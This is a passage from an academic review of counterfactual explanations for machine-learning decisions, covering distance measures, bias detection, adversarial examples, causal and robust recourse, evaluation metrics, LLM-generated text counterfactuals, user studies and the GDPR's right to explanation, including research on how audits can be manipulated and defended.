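| L1, divided by MAD | 3.3, 34.4, 0.1 | 3.3, 33.5, white |

Plain squared distance produces a counterfactual with a grade average of 5.3, on a scale that normally ends at 4. This happens because grade averages span a few points and test scores span dozens. Raising the grade average by 2 and the test score by 0.9, and changing race, gives a squared distance of 5.81. The answer in the last row, which changes race and raises only the test score, would have a squared distance of 31.25, so the impossible student is much closer by this measure than the possible one.

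Normalising by the standard deviation makes changes in the two variables comparable, and using the L1 distance then leaves the grade average unchanged. All three explanations come from the same network and concern the same student. A student given the first would conclude that grades matter most, while one given the last might not realise that grades matter at all. Because the distance function affects the explanation, anyone who reports a counterfactual should also report which one they used. Wachter and colleagues present the MAD-weighted distance only as a sensible first choice, to be refined for each task.

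Russell points out that the MAD of a variable with only two values is always zero, so the formula would divide by zero for race. He uses a scaled standard deviation for such variables instead.

### What a change of race shows

Race changes to white in all three counterfactuals. Changing race adds to the distance, so if the network ignored race, the closest counterfactual would leave it unchanged. Wachter and colleagues conclude that if a counterfactual changes someone's race, the model's treatment of that person depends on race. This assumes that the search found the closest counterfactual. An easy way to check is to keep the test score at 33.5, set race back to black and run the network again.

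A variable can affect a prediction even if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because a counterfactual gives only one way to reach a different result. For the three white students in the same test, the counterfactuals changed only the test score, but this is no evidence that race was irrelevant to their predictions.

Russell's follow-up shows how misleading such an omission can be. He trained a logistic regression on the same data and searched for further explanations of the same five students' predictions by ruling out changes that earlier explanations had used. He found more than one explanation for only two students. One of them, a white student, had a grade average of 3.1, a test score of 39.0 and an above-average prediction. The first explanation was that the prediction would have been below average if the test score had been 33.9. The third was that it would have been below average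 if the student had been black, with the same grades and test score. A student who received only the first explanation would have had no reason to suspect that race affected the prediction.

Only 6% of the people in the dataset were black, so the distance function heavily penalised a change of race. Russell notes that if the bias had been slightly weaker, the original method might never have revealed it, because changing the test score would always have counted as a smaller change. A better test for suspected discrimination is therefore to change race alone and see whether the decision changes. Wachter and colleagues say some fairness research takes this approach, and think large-scale statistics are better than explanations of individual decisions for finding systematic bias.

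### Three purposes, and the case for a closed model

Wachter and colleagues name three purposes for counterfactual explanations: understanding a decision, contesting it and altering a future one. A counterfactual serves these purposes to different degrees. It helps a person understand the decision in a limited way, by identifying some of the facts on which it depended.

A counterfactual explanation can help someone contest a decision by narrowing down what to check. A bank may hold thousands of items about an applicant, any of which could be wrong. In Russell's tests on credit data, according to one explanation, the applicant's decision would have been "good" if an external risk estimate had been 72 rather than −9. The value −9 is a code for a missing record, so the only problem with the application was a gap in the file, which the applicant could ask to have filled.

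A counterfactual explanation can help an applicant change a future decision only if the bank keeps using the same model, or at least one that treats income the same way. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a bank could promise to approve the loan if the applicant met the stated terms within a set period. They also acknowledge that a person who changes career to earn more may change other variables that affect the decision.

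The best counterfactual for one purpose can be useless for another. If a white student would have had a better prediction, the law student has a strong reason to contest the decision but no way to improve the prediction. To improve it, the student needs a counterfactual about something they can work towards, such as a higher test score, though that gives no grounds for complaint.

Wachter and colleagues argue that none of these purposes requires opening the "black box", that is, explaining the model's internal calculations. Such an explanation would be hard to follow, because a large network has millions of parameters and people can keep only about seven items in mind at once. It could also reveal trade secrets or other people's data. A counterfactual avoids both problems because it leaves those calculations out.

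Wachter and colleagues also argue against explaining a model by a simpler one that approximates it near a particular input. In their one-variable example, the simple model sloped up or down depending on how wide a range it had to cover. One version predicted a score of −10 at an input of −2.5, where the true score was 91.5. The counterfactual search correctly found a score of −10 at 2.15. The test favours counterfactuals because the goal is to find an input that produces a particular score. They concede that the counterfactual gives no information about the slope at the original input.

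This is a good argument that applicants don't need to see inside the model, but the bank still does, because the search uses the model's gradients. The applicant also has to trust that the bank ran the search properly. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving individuals or independent auditors an interface for requesting counterfactuals or computing their own. They accept that counterfactuals are not enough when people need to know how a whole system works.

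### Changing the input or the training data

Removing a training example $z$ also answers a "what if" question, but it changes the model's parameters $\theta$ rather than the input $x$. A counterfactual explanation compares $f(x,\theta)$ with $f(x',\theta)$, while the effect of removal is found by comparing $f(x,\theta)$ with $f(x,\theta_{-z})$, where $\theta_{-z}$ denotes the parameters learned without $z$.

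The two explanations can differ greatly for the same refusal. In the earlier example of a line fitted to three past decisions, the applicant with five missed payments stays above the cut-off of zero whichever past customer is removed, so no single removal reverses the refusal. With two missed payments instead of five, the applicant would have got the loan, because the line crosses zero at 2.2.

Finding the effect of removing training data requires retraining the model or estimating the result. A counterfactual explanation starts from a chosen effect, and the difficulty is finding a change to the input that produces it. Checking a proposed change takes one run of the model that made the decision, so random variation between training runs doesn't matter. Redundancy is also less of an obstacle, because the search can change several features at once. If a low income and a recent default would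 each be enough for a refusal, changing only one has no effect, but the search can change both.

A counterfactual depends on the measure of distance used to find it, whereas removing a specified training record requires no such measure. A counterfactual also does not show where the model learned the pattern it reveals. The law student's counterfactual shows that the network uses race, but a developer would have to change the training data and retrain the network to find out which past students' records led to this.

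## Choosing among counterfactuals: plausibility, causation and stability

Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant's income plus twice their savings is at least 10, with both amounts in units of £10,000. An applicant with an income of 4 and savings of 2 scores 8, so the bank refuses. It would have approved the loan if their income had been 6, if their savings had been 3, or if their income had been 5 and their savings 2.5. Infinitely many other combinations would also have worked, and each gives a true counterfactual explanation. Wachter and colleagues prefer the closest one, but the closest case may be impossible, or the applicant may have no way to reach it.

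### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The best-known cases are photographs that a network assigns to the wrong class with high confidence after changes too faint to see. Researchers find both adversarial examples and counterfactuals by searching for the smallest change to an input that alters the model's output.

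Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the two searches give the same answer. Take a linear score $f$ with weights $w$ and a target score $s$. With squared distance and a suitable setting of $\lambda$, the method of Wachter and colleagues changes the input by

$$\delta=\frac{s-f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,$$

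and so does DeepFool, a standard attack on image classifiers. For the bank, $f(x)=8$, $s=10$ and $w=(1,2)$, so the change is $(0.4, 0.8)$. The closest approved applicant has an income of 4.4 and savings of 2.8, whether one calls the result an explanation or an attack.

Pawelczyk and colleagues compared which features each method changed most on real data about incomes and bail decisions. The rank correlations between counterfactual and adversarial methods of the same type were between 0.90 and 1.00. However, they let every method change every feature, and a counterfactual search that could not change age or race would probably resemble an adversarial attack less.

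Wachter and colleagues had noticed that counterfactual explanations resemble adversarial examples, but argued that attacks use unsuitable distances, which spread tiny changes over many variables, and that the altered images are not "possible worlds". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both arguments. Changing a single pixel is often enough to make a network misclassify an image, and that change is sparse but explains nothing. Adversarial images also keep working when printed and photographed with a cheap camera, so they can occur in the world. Browne and Swift conclude that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally the same. The difference is whether the altered variables mean anything to people, as income does and the brightness of one pixel does not.

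Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two differ in kind, because the model must be wrong about an adversarial example but may be right about a counterfactual. A classifier of handwritten digits that never made a mistake would have no adversarial examples. A search for a counterfactual that turns a 3 into a 9 would still succeed, returning a picture of a 9, so the two concepts can't be identical.

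This seems right as a point about definitions, but it is hard to apply to loans. Nobody knows whether a hypothetical applicant with an income of 4.4 would have repaid, and Freiesleben accepts that some inputs have no true label. The paper is more useful in explaining why the same search method tends to produce explanations for loans and attacks for images. The training data cover almost none of the high-dimensional space of images, so the nearest input with a different label probably lies where the model is unreliable. This is less likely for a table with a few meaningful variables.

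Loan models can still be attacked. In Freiesleben's example, an applicant falsely claims to own two more pets, because the model happens to favour having more pets and the bank is unlikely to check. An applicant could also follow sensible-looking advice to increase their savings by borrowing £10,000 from a relative for the week of the application. They would reach savings of 3 and get the loan, but be no more able to repay it. So whether a counterfactual amounts to an attack can depend on how the applicant brings it about, which the altered input doesn't show.

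### Staying close to real data

One way to avoid impossible applicants is to search only among realistic ones. C-CHVAE first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. It then makes small changes to the compressed numbers and decodes the result into a full record, which tends to resemble the training data. Other methods steer the search towards a typical case of the desired class, or accept only counterfactuals reachable by a path through real cases.

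A counterfactual can look realistic and still be an adversarial example, a record that the model gets wrong. One method for making "natural" adversarial examples searches a compressed representation much as C-CHVAE does. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that the two methods have identical objectives if both use the same networks and may change every feature.

Restricting the search to realistic cases usually moves the counterfactual further from the applicant, and it can also hide faults in the model. If the bank's model would approve a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment, a realistic search will never reveal it. This doesn't hurt the applicant, but a developer would want to know, so it makes sense to restrict the search when advising applicants and to drop the restriction when testing the model.

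### Actions and their consequences

Recourse is a course of action by which a person could obtain a different decision. Advising the applicant to raise their income by 2 assumes that savings would stay at 2, but people who earn more often save more. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore treat an action as an intervention in a causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others. Their search looks for the action $A$ that solves

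$$\min_A\ \text{cost}(A)\quad\text{subject to the model approving } x_A,$$

where $x_A$ is the applicant after the action and all of its consequences.

Suppose each unit of income adds half a unit of savings, so that savings equal $0.5\times\text{income}+u$, where $u$ stands for everything else about the applicant. The first step is to find $u$ from the applicant's present figures, which give $u=2-0.5\times 4=0$. The second is to set income to a new value, say 5. The third is to calculate the resulting savings, which rise to 2.5, and the score, which becomes $5+2\times 2.5=10$. Income therefore needs to rise by only 1, half of what the applicant would need if income and savings were independent.

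Ignoring the consequences of a recommended change can also make advice fail. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives the example of a lender that requires income to exceed spending by 1, and an applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5. Earning 0.5 more would be enough if the applicant's spending stayed the same. If they spend half of any extra income, they need to earn 1 more, and if they spend all of it, no increase will be enough.

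Karimi and colleagues tried their method on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man whom the model rated as risky, the ordinary counterfactual was to be six years older. The causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the loan. By their measure, this took 42% less effort. Over 50 people, ordinary counterfactuals required on average 39% more effort for a logistic regression and 65% more for a decision tree. They prove that the causal method never requires more effort than the ordinary one if the causal model is correct. They took their causal model as given, so the experiment measures how much effort a correct one would save.

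The main objection to causal recourse is that the bank rarely knows the causal model and usually can't infer it from data alone. In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) describe a mortgage applicant for whom the same data fit two accounts, one in which savings reduce debt and one in which debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each account fails under the other, but a slightly harder action, which changes both savings and debt, works under both.

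Their method searches for one action that succeeds under every causal graph compatible with the data. Often no such action exists, so they also tried requiring success under only a certain share of the graphs. In a simulation with 20 variables and 1,000 people, the strict rule recommended an action to 341 people, and it worked for 251 of them. The relaxed rule recommended an action to 436 people, but it worked for only 184. At least 67 people therefore had a working action under the strict rule but not under the relaxed one, presumably because the relaxed search found them a less demanding action. The relaxed rule would still look better if a bank reported only how many applicants received a recommendation.

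### Hidden assumptions

Even a correct causal model of the variables may leave out the actions people take to change them, and one action can change several variables at once. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, consider a lender that looks at income and length of employment. An applicant who learns only that a higher income would have been enough might take a better-paid job, which resets their length of employment to zero, and be refused again. Waiting for a raise would increase both variables, so a smaller increase in income than the stated one might be enough.

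Scaling distances by the spread of the training data, as the MAD-weighted distance does, is another weakness, because the scale does not reflect how hard a change would be for a given person. A year of employment might count as much as $5,000 of income with one lender's data and $10,000 with another's. A counterfactual may also conflict with a person's other priorities, for example by favouring staying in a job that the applicant wants to leave for one with better health insurance.

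Changing a feature by the wrong amount can also backfire. If a model favours people who have spent two to four years in their job over those who have spent five or more, an applicant who stays too long ends up worse off. Lenders also set interest rates, so the changes that would secure a high-interest loan may be quite different from those that would secure a low-interest one.

Barocas and colleagues point out that to tailor its advice, the bank would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans, and that it has no duty to use this knowledge in the applicant's interest. Applicants would have to give up their privacy to get an explanation meant to increase their control over their lives.

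### Offering several alternatives

A less intrusive solution is to offer several counterfactuals and let the applicant choose. DiCE, a widely used method from Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, searches for $k$ of them at once, $c_1,\dots,c_k$, by minimising

$$\frac1k\sum_{i}\ell(f(c_i),y)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_i d(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det K,\qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+d(c_i,c_j)}.$$

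The first two terms have the same purpose as in the search by Wachter and colleagues, with $y$ as the desired result. The determinant favors a varied set of counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals a distance $d$ apart, it equals $1-1/(1+d)^2$, which is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and about 0.94 at a distance of 3. Users can fix some variables, limit the range of others, or give extra weight to a variable that is hard to change. After the search, DiCE reduces the number of changed variables.

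DiCE does not model causal relationships between features, so it may produce a counterfactual in which someone gains a degree and becomes younger. Mothilal and colleagues suggest filtering out such cases afterwards. DiCE can also fail to find enough valid counterfactuals. According to *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), nearly all of its counterfactuals were valid on three datasets about income and credit, but as few as 68% were valid on hospital triage data.

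DiCE also looks for variety in feature values, not in the actions that would produce them. A promotion and a second job might both raise income to 6, and DiCE would treat them as one counterfactual, even though they require very different things of the applicant.

The lender still has to choose which alternatives to show, and Barocas and colleagues warn that this gives it a new kind of power. It could, for example, show only the changes that lead to the interest rate it profits from most. Showing every alternative would remove that power but reveal the model, which many lenders want to keep secret. In the example, an applicant who knows that the rule is linear, and that an income of 6 or savings of 3 would only just have been enough, can draw a line through the two points and recover the bank's rule.

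### When the model or the applicant changes

Recourse takes time, and the bank may have a different model by the time the applicant returns. Barocas and colleagues note that lenders routinely retrain credit models, sometimes because borrowers have changed their behaviour in response to earlier explanations. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) accounts for this feedback by modelling how recommended actions change both the applicants' features and the real outcome, such as repayment. Its method, which still requires someone to supply the causal model, looks for advice that remains stable once people follow it.

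The closest counterfactuals are especially fragile because they lie exactly on the decision boundary. If the bank raises its cut-off from 10 to 10.5, it will again refuse everyone who did just enough to reach 10. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) cites two studies that found such failures. Rawal and colleagues showed that counterfactual methods give invalid advice when the data shift, and Pawelczyk and colleagues showed that counterfactuals may not carry over to another equally good model.

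Suppose a second model is just as accurate on past customers but approves applicants when twice their income plus their savings is at least 12. It also refuses the applicant, whose score is 10. Saving 1 more would be enough for the first model but not the second, while earning 2 more would be enough for both. If the applicant saves 1 more, the next decision therefore depends on which of the two equally accurate models the bank uses. "Savings of 3 would have been enough" is still a true explanation of the original refusal, but it is unreliable as advice.

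A robust method looks for a change that works under all the models the bank might plausibly use. Here the smallest such change raises income and savings by about 0.67 each, a total of 1.33, compared with 1 for the smallest change that satisfies the first model alone. Another approach is to require a margin beyond the decision boundary. The method of Li, Sinnott and colleagues, for example, can require the expected score to exceed the cut-off by a multiple of the score's standard deviation.

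Both approaches require more of the applicant and weaken the explanation. Freiesleben points out that a case further away than necessary can include changes that made no difference, such as a different gender, and a reader could mistake these for causes. A bank could avoid the conflict by giving the closest counterfactual as the explanation and a robust one as the recommendation.

An applicant's circumstances may change before they reapply, even if the model stays the same. Plečko and colleagues compare recourse to retaking an exam. A student who failed and then attends office hours has the same ability on the second attempt, but their sleep and stress may differ. The causal calculation above assumed that $u$ would still be 0. If an unexpected car repair lowers it to −0.3, an income of 5 comes with savings of 2.2, the score is 9.4, and the bank refuses again. If $u$ is as likely to fall as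 to rise, raising income by exactly 1 will succeed about half the time.

Plečko and colleagues therefore estimate a probability of success. They either assume how closely a person's circumstances at the two attempts are related or learn this from data on people observed before and after acting. Lenders may have such data on people who reapply, but these people may differ from those who don't.

### Training a model to mislead auditors

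Auditors sometimes check a model for discrimination by comparing how much people in each group would have to change to get a better result. Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest owner can train a model to pass this check even though one group could get a better result with much smaller changes.

The attack works because most searches start from the person's data and can stop at a local optimum. Slack and colleagues trained a model together with a small fixed change to its input, $\delta$. When the search starts from anyone's real data, it ends at a distant counterfactual, and the average distance is about the same for both groups. If the owner first adds $\delta$ to the data of the favoured group, the search ends at a much closer counterfactual. In one illustration, changing a man's age by half a year was enough to produce the closer result.

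They tested this with the method of Wachter and colleagues on a dataset for predicting violent crime in US communities. The average distance to a low-risk counterfactual was 35.7 for mostly black communities and 35.3 for other communities, so the model looked fair. Adding $\delta$ reduced the distance for the other communities to 1.8. The model's accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary model. With three other search methods and a second dataset, on credit, the distance usually fell by a factor of 2 to 5. Checking for realism would not have exposed the manipulation, because the counterfactuals found after adding $\delta$ were more typical of real data than those found without it.

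Every counterfactual that the auditor sees in this attack is valid, since it changes the prediction, but it isn't the closest one. The attack therefore exposes a weakness in unreliable searches, not in the definition of a counterfactual explanation, and Slack and colleagues call for methods that guarantee the best answer. The attack also assumes that the owner knows which method the auditor will use, though Slack and colleagues argue that audit procedures are often public.

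Slack and colleagues tried several defences. When the search started from a random point, the manipulation still made the required changes four times smaller. Adding random noise to the person's data before the search reduced this advantage to a factor of 1.2, and the manipulated model's accuracy fell to 75.3%. That loss seems to affect mainly the manipulator, because an honest bank's model doesn't become less accurate when an auditor adds noise to a search, though Slack and colleagues count it as a drawback of the defence. Using a network with a quarter of the parameters also helped, but accuracy fell from 80% to 72%, and an honest owner's model would lose accuracy too. Letting the search change fewer variables made manipulation harder with little loss of accuracy, but it also leaves applicants with fewer options.

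### Why metrics don't give a ranking

Papers usually compare counterfactual methods by four measures. Validity is the share of counterfactuals that produce the desired result. Proximity is the distance from the original input, and sparsity is the number of variables changed. Plausibility is often measured as the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest real case with the desired result. Suppose the nearest customer the bank has approved has an income of 5 and savings of 3. The table compares five valid counterfactuals for the applicant, with distance measured as the sum of the changes.

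| Income, savings | Distance from applicant | Variables changed | Distance to real customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4.4, 2.8 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 5, 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 5, 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Saving 1 more is best on proximity and ties for best on sparsity, while the real customer is best on plausibility. No measure determines which advantage matters more. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, finds the same conflict in published comparisons and concludes that no single method is best. Many methods minimise an objective that includes particular criteria, and the papers introducing them report good results on selected criteria. Even very similar methods can recommend changes to different variables.

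Stefanowski proposes running several methods and discarding any counterfactual that another one matches or beats on every measure. The remaining counterfactuals form the Pareto front. If too many remain, the program picks the one nearest to an imaginary ideal with the best value on each measure.

In the table, the first step removes only the income of 6, because savings of 3 are at least as good on every measure. But an applicant who expects a promotion and can't save might have wanted that option. With each measure rescaled from 0 to 1, the second step picks savings of 3, but if differences in plausibility count double, it picks the real customer. Equal weights are therefore also a preference, though Stefanowski sees it as an advantage that the method doesn't have to ask users for theirs.

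These measures also assess a counterfactual at only one point in time. When data change, a counterfactual that was valid last year may no longer be valid, and Stefanowski notes that evaluations rarely test for this. Stępka and Stefanowski make use of this instability by tracking how the recommended changes for groups of similar people shift over time, which shows where a model's decision boundary has moved.

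### Counterfactual text

For a text classifier, a counterfactual is an edited text, such as a film review with a few words changed so that the classifier labels it positive instead of negative. Gradient methods can't move directly from one word to another, so recent methods ask a language model to write the edit. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, present iFlip, which runs the classifier on each edit. If the label hasn't changed, the language model tries again with feedback, which may be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that mattered most, or the language model's own criticism of its edit. iFlip stops as soon as the label changes, because further editing can change it back.

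The table shows results for news articles, with Llama 3.3 70B as the editor and BERT, an older and smaller language model, as the classifier. The similarity score compares numerical representations of the two texts' meanings and equals 1 for identical texts.

| Method | Labels changed | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|
| FIZLE (one attempt) | 42% | 0.71 |
| CGG (one attempt, with important words marked) | 53% | 0.69 |
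| Causal What-Ifs (repeated self-criticism) | 64% | 0.46 |
| iFlip, own criticism | 90% | 0.53 |
| iFlip, all feedback | 98% | 0.46 |

Across all datasets and editors, iFlip raised validity by 78.8% on average and lowered similarity by about 5%. The comparison favours iFlip because it can keep trying until an edit changes the label given by the classifier that also scores it, while FIZLE and CGG get one attempt. Repeated attempts are still a good reason to use iFlip in practice, since a counterfactual that doesn't change the label doesn't explain the prediction. But a similarity of 0.46 suggests that many of the edited articles are close to new articles, which reveal little about which words in the original mattered. In a study with only three people and ten examples, participants preferred iFlip's edits to those of two older methods.

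A language model that makes a decision can also write its own counterfactual when asked how the input would have to differ for its answer to change. The iFlip experiments don't test this, because their language models explain a separate classifier, but they show that fluent edits aimed at a particular label often fail to produce it. With Qwen3-32B as the editor, only 16% of FIZLE's edited news articles changed the classifier's label. A model might be better at predicting its own answers, but the only way to find out is to give it the edited text and check its answer. This test should use a new conversation, because a model with its explanation still in context may simply answer to match it.

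## What people understand, and what the law asks for

Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant that its model would have approved the loan at an income of £45,000. This explanation may please the applicant, help them predict how the model would treat a friend, help them make a better decision, or give them grounds to contest the refusal. An explanation can do any one of these without the others, so we learn little about the rest from a study that measures only one. Researchers often measure none of them. According to Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, only 7% of papers proposing counterfactual methods include any test with users.

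### Liking an explanation

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals online. The counterfactuals came from three models, which predicted whether mushrooms were poisonous, how obese people were, and whether patients had heart disease. Each participant saw 12 counterfactuals, in tables that highlighted the changes, and judged whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Liedeker and colleagues compared the average ratings with seven automatic measures, including the distance from the original case, the number of variables changed and the distance to real data.

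Across all 85 counterfactuals, the trust score was the only measure reliably related to the overall rating. It is high when a counterfactual lies much closer to real cases of its new class than to those of any other class. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.31, which accounts for about 9% of their variance. The other six measures had correlations below 0.1 in absolute value.

The pattern also changed from one dataset to another. For mushrooms, several measures, including distance and the number of changes, correlated with some of the ratings at −0.38 to −0.64. For obesity, three measures had positive correlations of 0.37 to 0.52, and for heart disease no correlation was significant. Liedeker and colleagues infer that people wanted few, small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. The direction is uncertain because the rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to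 4 for "definitely no" and the paper doesn't mention reversing it. If the scores were not reversed, people preferred the larger changes for mushrooms, but in either case the measures are poor substitutes for asking people.

Combining the measures didn't help. On average, even the best type of statistical model predicted ratings less accurately than guessing the mean, and adding more than three or four measures made the predictions worse. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that current metrics don't capture key aspects of the quality people perceive. That may be right, but each dataset had only 25 to 30 counterfactuals, and a model with seven inputs can easily overfit so few cases even if every input is informative. Individual raters also agreed little with each other. If the average ratings had a reliability of 0.5, a perfect measure of the underlying quality would correlate with them at only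 about 0.71.

Answers to the five questions mostly rose and fell together, and a single component explained 74% of their variance. The ratings therefore seem to reflect a general impression. None of the questions tested whether a participant had understood the model.

### Predicting what the model will do

Warren, Keane and Byrne checked this in *Features of Explainability* (2022). Their 127 volunteers studied the decisions of a simple system that judged whether drivers were over the legal alcohol limit, then predicted its decisions. People who had seen counterfactuals predicted more accurately than those who had seen no explanation. They were no more accurate than people who had seen causal explanations, which state the reason for a decision directly, but they found the counterfactuals more satisfying and trusted them more.

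Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer built a game called the Alien Zoo to study how people learn from counterfactuals when they have no prior knowledge of the subject. Players choose plants to feed a group of aliens, and a model determines whether the group grows or shrinks. Players who regularly saw which choice would have produced a better result did better than those who received no explanation.

In another Alien Zoo experiment, from 2022, players learned less from counterfactuals restricted to realistic cases than from the closest ones. A survey after the game found no difference in the two groups' ratings of the experience, so the survey alone would have missed the effect. The result suggests that plausibility doesn't always help, though this may not apply to loans. Alien Zoo players don't know what a realistic diet looks like, but a loan applicant would notice that a counterfactual 19-year-old with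 30 years of employment is impossible.

The benefit did not appear in a more complicated task. Röber and colleagues asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of an AI model. One group received no explanation, and the other three received feature importance scores, a single counterfactual house, or an interval counterfactual. An interval counterfactual shows a range of values for each feature instead of one altered house, which might give people a broader idea of how the model behaves.

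After a first round with explanations, participants had to guess the AI's predictions for new houses. No type of explanation made a significant difference. Each house had ten features, so a handful of explanations may have revealed too little of the model's behaviour for anyone to reproduce it.

### Deciding with a model's help

In the first round, participants saw the AI's prediction with its explanation and then estimated the true price. The interval group's estimates were significantly closer to the truth than those of the group without explanations. The improvements for single counterfactuals (p = 0.08) and feature importance (p = 0.16) were not significant. In the last round, participants chose between giving their own estimate and letting the AI decide. The interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations, but this difference disappeared when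 the researchers hid three of the ten features.

The differences between the types of explanation were not statistically significant, so these results do not clearly show the superiority of interval explanations, although Röber and colleagues say they do. The smaller errors in the first round are also weak evidence of understanding. People generally made larger errors on their own than when they followed the AI, so an explanation that merely persuaded them to stay near the AI's prediction would have improved their estimates. This would also explain why the interval group was no better at guessing the AI's predictions.

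With explanations, people can decide more cases correctly overall yet catch fewer of an AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no advice and is right in 80 cases out of 100. Without explanations, a person follows 64 of the 80 correct pieces of advice and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so they decide 74 cases correctly. With explanations, they follow 76 of the correct ones and 18 of the wrong ones, so they decide 78 cases correctly but catch only 2 of the AI's mistakes instead of 10. Appropriate reliance means following good advice and rejecting bad advice, so a study has to report separately how often people do each.

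Several studies of examples as explanations have found this kind of harm. In *Evaluating XAI* (2021), van der Waa and colleagues tested a system that advised people on insulin doses for diabetes. Some participants were given a rule, some an example of a past situation, and some no explanation. Neither explanation improved their decisions, and both seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong. Only the rules improved understanding of the system, and only slightly.

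Ford, Kenny and Keane found a related effect in two experiments with 349 people in total, reported in *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020). Participants judged a network's classifications of handwritten digits, with or without similar training images as explanations. They judged the network's mistakes to be more correct when they saw the images. An image from the predicted class makes a prediction look reasonable whether or not it is right. A method scores well on the identical class test of Hanawa and colleagues if it always chooses such an image, so a method that does well on the test could make errors harder to notice.

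Examples can also help. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared examples with feature-based explanations on two prediction tasks. Feature-based explanations did not improve decisions and increased reliance on wrong advice from the AI. Examples led to better decisions than feature-based explanations did, and helped people and the AI together do better than either alone. This may be because a real case has a known outcome that people can check the prediction against.

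These experiments used examples similar to the case in question, so they don't show whether people would benefit from seeing the training records whose removal would most change the prediction. Such records can look unrelated to the case or carry the opposite label, and would probably confuse a person who wasn't told why they mattered.

### Contesting a decision

To contest a refusal, an applicant needs to find something wrong with it. Suppose the applicant earns £46,000, but the bank's file says £30,000. An applicant who is told that £45,000 would have been enough can see that the file is wrong. But if the file instead contains someone else's default, the closest counterfactual may still change only the income, and the applicant would have no reason to ask about the default.

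Studies of how people contest decisions often ask whether they consider the process fair. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues asked 267 people about a fictional loan decision in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023). Explanations made people feel better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. These perceptions matter for public trust, but people who feel well informed can still miss a mistake in their file.

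### Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR

In the European Union, the right to an explanation exists largely so that people can contest decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

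Article 15(1)(h) entitles the same person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing. These rights can also apply to a company that only calculates a credit score. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that the score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender or another company "draws strongly" on it, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

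When Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017, they argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to have an individual decision explained. The regulation mentions such an explanation only in Recital 71, part of its introduction, which is not binding by itself. They suggested that organisations offer counterfactuals anyway, because these could help people understand and contest decisions without requiring the organisation to reveal its algorithm. The Court of Justice has since rejected this narrow reading of the law but given some support to counterfactuals.

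### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK asked how the assessment worked, and Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to disclose more than it already had. The information it had given CK indicated very good credit, although the assessment had found CK not creditworthy.

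In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision-making mechanism works and of its result in their case. Even if the system is complex, the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. A mathematical formula or a description of every step does not meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

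Paragraph 62 comes close to describing a counterfactual explanation. It says that for profiling like this, the Austrian court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. The wording permits this kind of explanation without requiring it, and leaves the decision to the national court. It also doesn't specify how to choose the variation, so a bank could describe the smallest change, several alternatives, or a change the applicant could never make.

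A single counterfactual would probably not always be enough. Paragraph 62 has to be read with the requirement that people can understand which of their data the organisation used. A counterfactual that changes only income does not show that the model also used the applicant's address. A safer explanation would list the data used and give one or more counterfactuals. The explanation must also describe the calculation that produced the decision, which a counterfactual computed from a simpler approximation of the bank's model would not reliably do.

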